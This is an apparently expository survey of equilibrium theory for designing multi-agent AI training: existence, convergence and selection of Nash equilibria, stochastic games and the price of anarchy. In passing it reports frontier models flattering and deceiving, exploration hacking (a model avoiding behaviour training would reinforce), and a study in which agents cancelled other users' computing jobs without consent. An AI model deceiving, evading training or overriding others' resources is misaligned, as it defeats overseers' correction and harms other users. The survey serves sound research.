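# Nash Equilibria and Human-Desirable Outcomes: Existence, Convergence and Selection in Multi-Agent Learning

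## Games, equilibria and desirable outcomes

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only its own strategy. Economists and biologists use equilibria to predict where behaviour will settle, and some AI researchers want to use them for design. Several proposals for training AI systems make the systems players in a game, set the rules so that the equilibrium outcome is one people would want, and rely on training to bring the players to that equilibrium.

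The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research body, aims to find incentives and mechanisms that direct strategic AI agents to desirable equilibria, as set out in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, one part of its research agenda. The institute notes that frontier models already flatter and deceive, which it considers arguably evidence of strategic behaviour. It also hopes that safety methods designed for strategic agents will keep working as models become more capable. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, its first grants include one to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who with colleagues will apply the economics of rules, incentives and information to the control of advanced AI. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) approaches equilibria through the possibility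 that powerful AI systems acting for different parties will fail to cooperate, with results as bad as destructive conflict.

### Finite games

A finite game has a finite number of players, each with a finite set of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. The players choose at the same time. A standard example, the stag hunt, goes back to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, where a group can catch a deer only if every hunter stays at his post, but any of them would leave to chase a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) reduces the story to two hunters and three payoffs. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3, whatever the other does. Two hunters who go after the stag together get 4 each, and one who goes after it alone gets 0. In the table, hunter 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

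| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Players may randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. Players who randomise do so independently, and each cares about its expected payoff. If hunter 1 hunts stag with probability p and hunter 2 with probability q, hunter 1 expects

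U₁ = 4pq + 3(1 − p).

A best response is a strategy that maximizes a player's payoff given the other players' strategies. Against a hunter who goes for stag with probability q, stag earns 4q and hare earns 3. Stag is therefore the best response when q is above 3/4, and hare is when q is below 3/4. At exactly 3/4, the two actions and any mixture of them earn the same.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to all the others. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, put the same condition as an announcement test: if all the players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. Learning methods usually get only close to such a point, so the theory also needs an approximate version. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2022), in *Independent Learning in Stochastic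 Games*, call a pair of strategies (π₁, π₂) an ε-Nash equilibrium if, for every alternative π₁′ open to player 1,

U₁(π₁, π₂) ≥ U₁(π₁′, π₂) − ε,

and the matching condition holds for player 2. No player can then gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Setting ε to zero gives back the exact Nash equilibrium.

The stag hunt has three equilibria. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium because a hunter who switches to hare lowers their payoff from 4 to 3. Both hunting hare is another because a hunter who switches to stag lowers their payoff from 3 to 0. In the third, which is mixed, each hunts stag with probability 3/4, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare. This equilibrium is a poor one for the hunters. They catch a stag together with probability 9/16, one of them gets nothing with probability 3/8, and each earns 3 on average, the same payoff that hunting hare guarantees.

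The two pure equilibria are strict, meaning that a player who alone changes strategy does worse. The mixed equilibrium is not strict, because a hunter whose partner plays stag with probability 3/4 expects a payoff of 3 from any strategy.

A small ε limits what a player could gain by deviating, but it does little to identify which equilibrium is nearby. If both hunters choose stag with the same probability, between 3/4 and 1, either could gain at most 1/16 by switching, with the maximum at a probability of 7/8. A proof that learning ends in a 1/16-equilibrium therefore doesn't establish whether the pair always takes the stag or takes it 9 times in 16.

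Holt and Roth list several ways to read an equilibrium, including as advice that nobody would regret following if the others follow theirs, an agreement that needs no outside enforcement, and a potential resting point for players who keep adjusting to one another. Training depends on the last reading, but the definition of equilibrium does not guarantee that adjusting players will settle at one. In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, neither hunter would regret playing their part if the other does too. But if hunter 1's probability of hunting stag rises slightly above its equilibrium value of 3/4, hunter 2's best response is to hunt stag with certainty. Hunter 1's best response is then to do the same, and the pair ends far from where it started. If the probability falls slightly below 3/4, both end up hunting hare.

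### Stochastic games

A single simultaneous choice is too simple a model for most of what AI systems learn to do. Lloyd Shapley introduced a richer one, the stochastic game or Markov game, in 1953. *Stochastic games* (Solan and Vieille, 2015) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Play moves through a set of states. At each step the players see the current state s and choose their actions simultaneously. The joint action a then determines a reward rᵢ(s, a) for each player i and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one received now.

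A strategy in such a game is a policy, a rule that gives the player's action probabilities. In general the rule may draw on the whole history of play. A stationary policy uses only the current state. The value of a set of policies to player i, starting from state s, is the discounted sum of rewards that the player can expect. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, also write it recursively, as the expected reward now plus the discounted value of wherever play goes next:

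Vᵢ(s) = E[ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ].

The expectation is over the players' random actions and the random next state. In Deng and colleagues' definition, a set of stationary policies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise its value from any starting state by changing only its own policy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its value by more than ε this way. At least one Nash equilibrium in stationary policies always exists when the numbers of players, states and actions are finite. Testing a policy only against stationary alternatives is enough, because a policy that also depends on past play can't do better when the other players' policies are stationary. The remaining player then faces an ordinary decision problem with no adapting opponents, and Ozdaglar and colleagues note that such a problem always has a stationary solution.

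A stochastic game with one state and γ = 0 is a finite game. If γ is 0.9 instead, the stag hunt is repeated every day. Two hunters who always go for stag each have a value of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, while two who always go for hare each have a value of 30. Both pairs of policies are still equilibria.

More states can change that. Suppose killing a stag leaves the forest bare for one day, during which every action earns 0. The daily payoffs in the stocked forest are the same as in the table. Hunting stag together is now worth V = 4 + 0.81V, or about 21, because the hunters earn nothing every second day. A hunter who switches to hare earns 3 every day, because no stag dies and the forest never empties, so switching is worth 30. Hunting stag together is therefore no longer an equilibrium, although it would still look like one from the immediate rewards alone. In the stocked forest, hunting hare is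 the only stationary equilibrium behaviour left.

### Desirable for whom

One way to judge outcomes is by the players' own payoffs. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. In the one-day stag hunt, only the outcome where both hunt the stag is Pareto optimal, since it gives each hunter the highest possible payoff.

The designer's objective is the function by which the people who set up a game rank its outcomes, and it need not be related to the rewards the players pursue. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, a 2003 paper on groups of learning agents, distinguishes the two. A "world utility" G scores the agents' joint move, and each agent has its own private utility. The agents are at a Nash equilibrium if each agent's move maximises its private utility given the others' moves. Whether G is high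 there depends on how well the private utilities are aligned with G.

An equilibrium is desirable only relative to a stated objective, so two designers can correctly analyze the same stag hunt and still disagree about which equilibrium is better. A landowner who wants the largest total catch scores the joint stag hunt at 8, the joint hare hunt at 6 and a mismatch at 3. A gamekeeper who wants to preserve the herd prefers the hare equilibrium and counts the stag equilibrium as a failure, even though it is strict and Pareto optimal.

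### What a guarantee has to cover

For the landowner, an equilibrium is desirable if it yields the full total of 8. The most reassuring result would be that every equilibrium is desirable, but in the stag hunt the hare and mixed equilibria both yield only 6. At least one equilibrium there is desirable, but that is little guide to what the hunters will do. Some other games have no desirable equilibrium. Holt and Roth describe social dilemmas, in which the socially desirable action is not an equilibrium.

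In practice, the landowner needs a guarantee about which equilibrium a given learning method reaches. For example, two hunters might each start with a belief about how often the other hunts stag, choose the best response to it, and update the belief as they observe each other's choices. If both start at 1/2, they expect 2 from stag and 3 from hare. Both choose hare, and seeing the other do the same keeps them there. If both start at 0.8, they expect 3.2 from stag and settle on it permanently. The game and learning rule are the same in both cases, so the guarantee must also specify the starting point. Such a guarantee can hold even when the game has bad equilibria. If a shared stag is worth 7 instead of 4, hunters who start at 1/2 expect 3.5 from stag and choose it, although hunting hare together is still an equilibrium.

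A full guarantee therefore joins four claims:

1. Existence: the game has an equilibrium in the policies available to the players.
2. Desirability: at least one equilibrium does well by the designer's objective.
3. Convergence: the learning method brings the players to an equilibrium.
4. Selection: the equilibrium they reach is a desirable one.

Existence, convergence and selection are interdependent. The claim that every equilibrium is desirable is trivially true of a game with no equilibrium, so it is useful only if one exists. If equilibria exist and all of them are desirable, convergence to any of them is enough, and selection is not a problem. Nash observed that in a two-person zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium. Selection therefore does not affect the players' expected payoffs, but it may still matter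 to a designer whose objective differs from those payoffs.

Players can fail to converge, at least for a while, even when a game has only one equilibrium. Ozdaglar and colleagues describe a classroom game in which each student picks a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. In the only equilibrium, everybody picks 0. Real students' picks average around 30, so the winning number is near 20, and a student who works out the equilibrium and picks 0 loses. When the class repeats the game and sees the results, the picks fall towards 0.

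UK AISI's alignment team wants proofs that a system will meet a specification given enough data, training time and network capacity. It is starting with methods such as debate, a training game meant to make honest answers the winning strategy. Such proofs are claims about the equilibria of games, and the team acknowledges that it still needs some reason to believe that training which has converged has reached an equilibrium. It raises this problem in connection with exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the behaviour that training would reinforce. Even long training could then converge without the model trying a policy that would be better for it, so the result would not be an equilibrium.

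## When a stochastic game has an equilibrium

Every finite stochastic game with discounting has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Fink (1964) proved this in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game* by reducing the problem to finding a fixed point, meaning a set of policies that a certain map sends back to itself.

### The fixed-point proof

When every player's policy is fixed, the recursive equation for player i's values is a system of linear equations, one per state. Fink shows that this system has exactly one solution, because every eigenvalue of its matrix is at least 1 − γ in absolute value. Any set of stationary policies therefore gives each player exactly one value in each state.

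Now let player i alone choose its policy, which makes this a single-agent decision problem. Take any guess v at what each state is worth to the player, and update it with

(Tv)(s) = max E[ rᵢ(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where the maximum is over player i's action probabilities in state s. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the updated guesses differ by at most γd. A map that shrinks distances like this is called a contraction. Applying it repeatedly leads from any guess to the same fixed point, which gives the best value player i can obtain from each state.

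In the game where a kill leaves the forest bare for a day, suppose the other hunter always goes for stag and γ is 0.9. If the initial guess is 0 for every state, successive updates raise the value of the stocked forest to 4, 6.6, 8.9 and so on, approaching 30. Stag is the best action in the first update, because future rewards are still valued at 0, and hare is the best action in every later update.

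In Fink's proof, a best response is a policy that achieves these best values from every state. Within a state, the player's expected payoff is linear in its action probabilities, so the optimal choices are the best actions and all mixtures of them. The set of best responses is therefore nonempty and convex, meaning that any weighted average of two best responses is also a best response.

Convexity depends on requiring the best value from every state, not only from the starting one. Suppose a player first goes left or right, and can earn the same amount either way by acting well afterwards. A policy that goes left and acts well there, but would act badly on the right, is optimal from the starting state. So is a policy that goes right and acts well there, but would act badly on the left. The average of the two policies goes each way half the time and then acts badly half the time, so it is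 not optimal.

Fink's map sends a set of policies, one per player, to every combination of the players' best responses to it. Its graph is closed, meaning that if a sequence of policy sets approaches π and best responses to them approach a limit, that limit is a best response to π. This holds because the best values a player can achieve change continuously with the opponents' policies. The best responses can still jump. In the one-day stag hunt, the best response switches from hare to stag when the partner's probability of hunting stag passes 3/4. At exactly 3/4, every mixture of the two is a best response, so the graph has no gap there.

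Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to maps of this kind. If a map sends each point of a closed, bounded and convex set to a non-empty convex subset of that set, and its graph is closed, then at least one point belongs to its own image. Here such a point is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. If both hunters in the one-day stag hunt use the same probability, the graph of the best response crosses the diagonal at 0, 3/4 and 1, the game's three equilibria.

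With a single state and γ = 0, the result reduces to Nash's theorem for finite games. *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games* (Takahashi, 1964) extends the argument to infinite action sets, provided that they are compact and that payoffs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the actions. In place of discounting, play in Takahashi's games stops at every step with at least some fixed positive probability, which has the same effect. The proof replaces Kakutani's theorem with a generalisation by Fan and Glicksberg.

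None of this gives a procedure for finding an equilibrium. The contraction works only while the other players' policies stay fixed. If one hunter starts with stag and the other with hare, and each keeps switching to the best response to the other's last choice, they swap actions forever. Shapley's earlier proof for two-player zero-sum games included a convergent procedure, but Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that it has no counterpart in general-sum games, because different equilibria can give a player different values. Researchers also believe that no efficient algorithm finds an equilibrium in general.

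Kakutani's theorem doesn't limit the number of fixed points, so the proof gives no reason to expect a unique equilibrium. It also gives no reason to expect a good one, because it doesn't use the designer's objective and holds even for games in which every equilibrium is bad for the designer.

### Randomisation with nothing hidden

A stationary equilibrium may require players to randomise, even in a perfect-information stochastic game, where only one player has a choice in each state. If such a game is zero-sum, deterministic stationary policies are enough for an equilibrium. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, recall that they are not always enough in general-sum games. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman found a two-player game with two states and two actions per state whose only stationary equilibrium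 is mixed.

In one game of this form that is easy to check by hand, player 1 controls state 1 and player 2 controls state 2. The player in control either keeps play in the current state or sends it to the other, and γ = 3/4.

| Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

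If both players always keep, player 1 has a value of 4 in state 1 and would get 9 by sending. If player 1 sends and player 2 keeps, player 2 has a value of 4 in state 2 and would get about 5.1 by sending as well. If both send, player 1 earns nothing and prefers to keep. If player 1 keeps and player 2 sends, player 2 gains by switching to keep, so both players keep again. At least one player therefore gains by deviating from any deterministic pair of policies. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

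Hansen and Nie construct three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium contains irrational probabilities. A program that stores probabilities as fractions can only approximate such an equilibrium.

### Infinitely many states

Many environments have a continuum of states, such as the position and speed of a robot, and Fink's proof does not carry over to them. *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces* (Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel, 2024) identifies the closed graph as the main difficulty. With uncountably many states, no suitable notion of distance or convergence between policies gives the best responses a closed graph in general.

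Another approach works with values instead of policies. Given a guess about what each state will be worth tomorrow, today's choice in each state is a one-shot game, and the payoffs of its equilibria are the possible values for today. A guess that reproduces itself corresponds to an equilibrium of the whole game. The obstacle this time is that the set of equilibrium payoffs may not be convex. In the one-day stag hunt, for example, the equilibrium payoffs are 3 each or 4 each, with nothing in between. A public random signal would fill the gap, since the hunters could toss a coin every morning and hunt stag only on heads. Equilibria with such a signal exist under standard conditions, but the original game does not include one.

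Without the signal, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. Levy published a counterexample in 2013, and in 2015 Levy and McLennan reported an error in it and supplied a new counterexample. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2017) summarises this history. The new game has finitely many players and actions, a continuum of states, and transition probabilities that all have densities with respect to one fixed measure. It meets the usual regularity conditions, so a general existence theorem needs further conditions.

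He and Sun give a sufficient condition called a decomposable coarser transition kernel. The density of the next state must be a finite sum of products, each with two factors. The first factor may depend on the previous state and actions but varies only coarsely with the next state. The second may vary finely with the next state but does not depend on the past. The fine variation then works like a built-in coin toss. If the forest's state included the exact morning temperature, and the hunters' actions didn't affect its last digits, the hunters could use those digits to choose between stag and hare. The condition covers economic models in which random shocks depend on discrete earlier decisions, such as whether a firm entered a market.

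Approximate equilibria are much easier to guarantee. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, prove that a stationary ε-equilibrium exists for every ε above zero. Their assumptions cover Levy and McLennan's counterexample, which has no exact stationary equilibrium. Saldi and colleagues get approximate equilibria from an explicit construction, under a weaker continuity condition on the transitions. They divide a compact state space into small cells, treat each cell as one state, and apply Fink's theorem to the resulting finite game. If the cells are small enough, an equilibrium of the finite game is an ε-equilibrium of the original. Since learning methods usually reach only approximate equilibria, Levy and McLennan's counterexample is a smaller problem for training than for the theory. Exact equilibria exist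 under mild conditions if policies may depend on the history of play.

Infinite action sets can rule out equilibria even in a single-state game. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins. Any ordinary probability distribution puts nearly all its weight below some number N, and the opponent can win almost every time by naming N, so no pair of mixed strategies is an equilibrium. Probabilities ordinarily have to be countably additive, meaning that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. A July 2026 theorem shows that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if mixed strategies only have to satisfy this rule for finite unions.

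A player of the number game can then use a strategy that gives each individual number probability 0 and the whole set of numbers probability 1. No computer can draw a number from such a distribution. If both players use such strategies, expected payoffs also depend on the order of averaging. Player 1's chance of winning is 0 if one averages over player 2's number first, and 1 if one averages over player 1's number first, so computing payoffs requires an extra rule. The theorem also covers stochastic games with bounded payoffs, if one treats a whole policy as a single action. But the equilibrium is then a finitely additive lottery over policies, rather than a stationary policy that a learning method could store and run.

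### Play without discounting

Fink's proof requires γ < 1, and the equilibrium it yields can depend on the value of γ. A designer who cares about long-run performance may want policies that remain an equilibrium for all sufficiently patient players. Solan's *Uniform Equilibrium* defines a uniform ε-equilibrium as a single set of policies that is an ε-equilibrium for every discount factor close enough to 1 and in every sufficiently long finite game. Payoffs are per-step averages, which keeps them comparable as the horizon grows. The policies may depend on the history of play.

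Solan uses a game by Flesch and colleagues to illustrate why they may have to. Each day, three players simultaneously choose whether to continue or quit. If everybody continues, they earn nothing that day and play goes on. As soon as anybody quits, the game ends, and the players receive the payoffs below every day from then on.

| Who quits | Payoffs to players 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1, 3, 0 |
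| Player 2 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Player 3 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 |

For any γ below 1, Fink's theorem still guarantees a stationary equilibrium. When γ is 0.99, each player in one such equilibrium quits with a probability of just under 1% a day. These policies are not an equilibrium for more patient players, because each player gets about 4/3 in the long run but could get about 3/2 by never quitting while the others keep to their policies. As γ approaches 1, the quitting probability in this equilibrium falls to zero. In the limit everybody continues forever and gets nothing, although any player could get 1 by quitting.

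Flesch and colleagues proved that without discounting the game has no stationary equilibrium, not even an approximate one for small ε, but that it does have a cyclic one. On the first day player 1 quits with probability 1/2, on the second day player 2 does, on the third player 3 does, and the cycle repeats until somebody quits. The expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1. On the first day, player 1 expects 1 from either quitting or continuing, so quitting with probability 1/2 is a best response. Player 2 expects 1/2 from quitting and 2 from continuing, and therefore continues. Player 3 expects 1 either way. The same reasoning applies on later days with the roles rotated.

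Vieille proved in 2000 that every finite two-player stochastic game has a uniform ε-equilibrium for every positive ε. Whether this holds for three or more players is open in general. Solan proved that it holds for three-player absorbing games, which have only one state that play can ever leave, as in the quitting game. *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure* (Solan and Vieille, 2025) proves the same for a class of absorbing games with any number of players. In these games the players earn nothing until play ends and something positive afterwards. The class also restricts the joint actions that keep play going. If two such joint actions are linked whenever they differ in only one player's action, each connected group must contain one at which several players can end play by acting together, but no smaller number of them could.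 The quitting game fails this condition because any player can end it alone.

In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, posted in November 2026, Neyman still describes the general case as a "foundational open problem". However, Munk and Solan, in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, recount a proof that every finite stochastic game has a uniform approximate equilibrium if a coordinating device can send each player a private message at every stage.

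Whether uniform equilibrium payoffs exist also matters to a designer who keeps discounting but is unsure how patient the players are. Neyman shows that if a finite game has such payoffs, finitely many sets of policies cover all possible time preferences. Each set is an ε-equilibrium with nearly the same payoffs throughout its own range of preferences. These policies may need to depend on past play, even in games where a policy without memory would be optimal for any single known discount factor.

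### Policies that a network can represent

All the theorems above assume that players can choose from a rich set of policies. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some of these policies, so it may be unable to represent an equilibrium of the full game.

In matching pennies, the simplest case, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads with probability 1/2. If each player instead has a network that outputs a single action and cannot randomise, there are four pairs of policies, and in each the loser would gain 2 by switching. The restricted game therefore has no equilibrium, nor even an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 2, so more training cannot produce one.

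Networks that can randomise may have the same problem if they cannot tell states apart. Let player 2 secretly choose heads or tails at the start, while player 1 puts down two coins, one after the other. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if both coins match player 2's choice, and otherwise nothing changes hands. Player 1's network has the same probability p of showing heads in every state. If player 2 chooses heads with probability q, player 1 expects

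U₁ = qp² + (1 − q)(1 − p)².

For any q, this curve bends upwards in p, so player 1 does best at p = 0 or p = 1. But if player 1 always shows heads, player 2 chooses tails, and player 1 would rather always show tails. Player 2 then switches to heads, which makes player 1 switch back to heads, so no pair (p, q) is an equilibrium.

The existence proof also works for a closed convex subset of policies if the restriction applies to each state separately. One such restriction is a rule that every action must have a probability of at least 1%. Fink remarks that the proof works for any closed convex subset, but the two-coin game is a counterexample. Policies with the same p in every state form a closed convex set, but this restriction ties the states together, and the restricted game has no equilibrium.

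Player 1 could restore it by choosing at random between two networks before play, one that always shows heads and one that always shows tails. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) uses a classical theorem to show that equilibria in such lotteries over policies exist in a broad class of games. It also warns that the lotteries are hard to learn, because a distribution over a continuum of random policies must itself be approximated. In convex Markov games, a player's goal may be any concave function of how often it takes each action in each state, so players can be rewarded for varied behaviour or for imitating a person. The best responses no longer form a convex set of policies, so Kakutani's theorem does not apply and Fink's proof fails. The paper still proves that equilibria in single policies exist, because each set of best responses can shrink continuously to a point.

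Gradient-based training improves a network through small changes, so a weaker target is a local equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by any sufficiently small change to its own policy. Every Nash equilibrium within the available policies is a local equilibrium, but at a local equilibrium a player may still be able to gain a lot from a larger change. For example, in a version of the two-coin game without player 2, player 1 earns 3 for two heads, 1 for two tails and 0 for a mixed pair. If each coin independently shows heads with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p² + (1 − p)². Always showing tails earns 1, and any slight increase in p lowers the payoff, so p = 0 is a local equilibrium even though always showing heads would earn 3. Training that follows the gradient from any p below 1/4 ends at p = 0.

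A local equilibrium may not exist either. In the original two-coin game, both players' gradients are zero at p = q = 1/2, so training with exact gradients that starts there stays there. But when q = 1/2, any change to p from 1/2, however small, would be better for player 1.

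## Why an equilibrium can be a bad outcome

An equilibrium can be bad for three reasons. Self-interest can keep the players in an outcome that all of them dislike. A game can have good and bad equilibria, and the players can end up in a bad one. Or the players can do well by their own rewards but produce an outcome the designer didn't want. A better way of selecting among equilibria helps only if the game has a good one.

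### Self-interest

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, with payoffs such as these:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1: defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It also has the lowest total payoff in the table, so a learning method that always finds the equilibrium always produces the worst result for the pair.

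*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) measures such losses by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For payoffs, the corresponding ratio is the highest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, which is 6/2 = 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. It is also 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the price of anarchy is 4/3 and the price of stability is 1.

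A price of stability above 1 means that no equilibrium reaches the highest total payoff, however well the players learn. When the price of anarchy is close to 1, the total is nearly optimal whichever equilibrium they reach. Neither ratio has a general upper limit. For example, both rise to 30 if the payoff from mutual defection falls from 1 to 0.1.

An equilibrium can be much worse than the best possible outcome. Suppose n firms need a connection between the same two cities, and the firms on a line split its cost equally. One line costs 1 and the other costs n. If all the firms use the expensive line, each pays 1, and a firm that moves to the cheap line alone also pays 1. No firm gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, even though its total cost is n times the lowest possible. According to *The ring design game with fair cost allocation*, n is also the largest price of anarchy (the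 ratio of the worst equilibrium's total cost to the lowest possible total cost) that a network game of this type can have.

Even the best equilibrium can be inefficient. Suppose three firms can either split the cost of a 1.01 line equally or build private lines that cost 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. If all three shared, each would pay about 0.337, so the third firm would prefer its private line at 0.333. The other two would then pay 0.505 each, so the second firm would leave as well. The first would then face the full 1.01 and build its own line for 1. The only equilibrium therefore costs about 1.83 in total, although sharing would cost 1.01. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues) proves that in networks of one-way links with n firms, the price of stability, which is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest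 possible total cost, is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 firms.

For some games one can bound the loss at every equilibrium. Roughgarden's method, the smoothness argument, starts from the total C(s) of the players' costs Cᵢ(s) at an outcome s. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every pair of outcomes s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

Each term on the left is what player i would pay after moving alone from s to its own part of s*. Now let s be an equilibrium and s* the cheapest outcome. No player gains by moving alone, so C(s) is no larger than the left-hand side. It follows that C(s) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s), and if μ is below 1, rearranging gives

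C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*).

Road networks are the standard application. Suppose that the delay on each road equals the number of cars on it, and that a certain road carries z cars at equilibrium and y cars in the best plan. A driver who moves to this road alone meets at most z + 1 cars, so the road adds at most y(z + 1) to the left-hand side. For whole numbers,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z²,

where y² and z² are the road's total delay in the best plan and at equilibrium. Adding up the roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3. Total travel time at equilibrium is therefore at most 5/2 times the minimum. The same bound holds whenever delays are straight-line functions of traffic with non-negative coefficients, whatever the shape of the network.

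The average total cost obeys this bound in the limit if every player's average regret goes to zero, even if the players never reach an equilibrium. A player's regret is how much better it would have done by always playing the best fixed action. The bound still applies because the smoothness inequality holds at every outcome the players pass through. The designer therefore does not have to ensure that the players converge to an equilibrium or select a particular one. But the bound covers only the sum of the players' own costs, so it does not protect people who live beside the road. One could apply it to a stochastic game by treating each policy as a single action, but would first have to prove the inequality for every pair of policy sets.

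Language-model agents don't always meet even the condition on regret. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between roads after receiving a routing tip. Adding one sentence that warned that others might follow the tip made the agents crowd onto one road and raised the average travel time from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, so this bad outcome was not an equilibrium.

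A similar doubt applies to agents that work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings. In one, researchers' agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, developers' agents share the machines that test code before a release deadline. In a third, each urgent patient at a fully booked clinic has an agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order.

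| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Code release | Share of the best achievable value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arrange a group order or booking, and one user makes a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams without a message channel reached only 7% of the best value in this setting and 2% in the computing one. In the clinic setting, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them.

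Paliskara and colleagues did not test whether any agent could have served its own user better by acting differently. Much of what went wrong doesn't look like a prisoner's dilemma. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and an agent that never acts does nothing for its own user. In the personal-assistant setting, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the request was in its context only 47–67% of the time when it committed.

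Some of the most effective fixes did not change the users' goals. When the agents in the code-release setting knew the release manager's priorities and a team lead dropped the last item, the teams reached 97% of the best value, more than the coordinator achieved. Stricter booking instructions raised the clinic teams to 95% and 92%. Behaviour that looks like conflict did not always harm the group. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent, and those episodes usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without interference.

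### Too many equilibria

Repeating a game adds equilibria, because players can respond to each other's past behaviour. Suppose two players face the prisoner's dilemma every day with a discount factor of 0.9, and both cooperate until somebody defects, after which both defect forever. Continued cooperation gives each player a discounted total of 30. A player who defects gets 5 today and 1 a day afterwards, for a discounted total of 14, so mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium.

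The same threat can support an unfair arrangement. Suppose the plan is for both players to cooperate on odd days, and for player 1 to defect while player 2 cooperates on even days. If either player departs from the plan, both defect forever. Player 1 averages 4 a day and player 2 averages 1.5. Player 2 still does better by following the plan, which is worth about 15.8 from an odd day onward, against 14 for defecting, and about 14.2 from an even day onward, against 10. Defecting every day from the start is still an equilibrium.

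Folk theorems generalise this example. A payoff is individually rational for a player if it is at least as high as the most the player can get when the others try to minimise that player's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1 a day. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) summarises the result for repeated games, which is that sufficiently patient players can sustain roughly any feasible combination of individually rational payoffs in an equilibrium.

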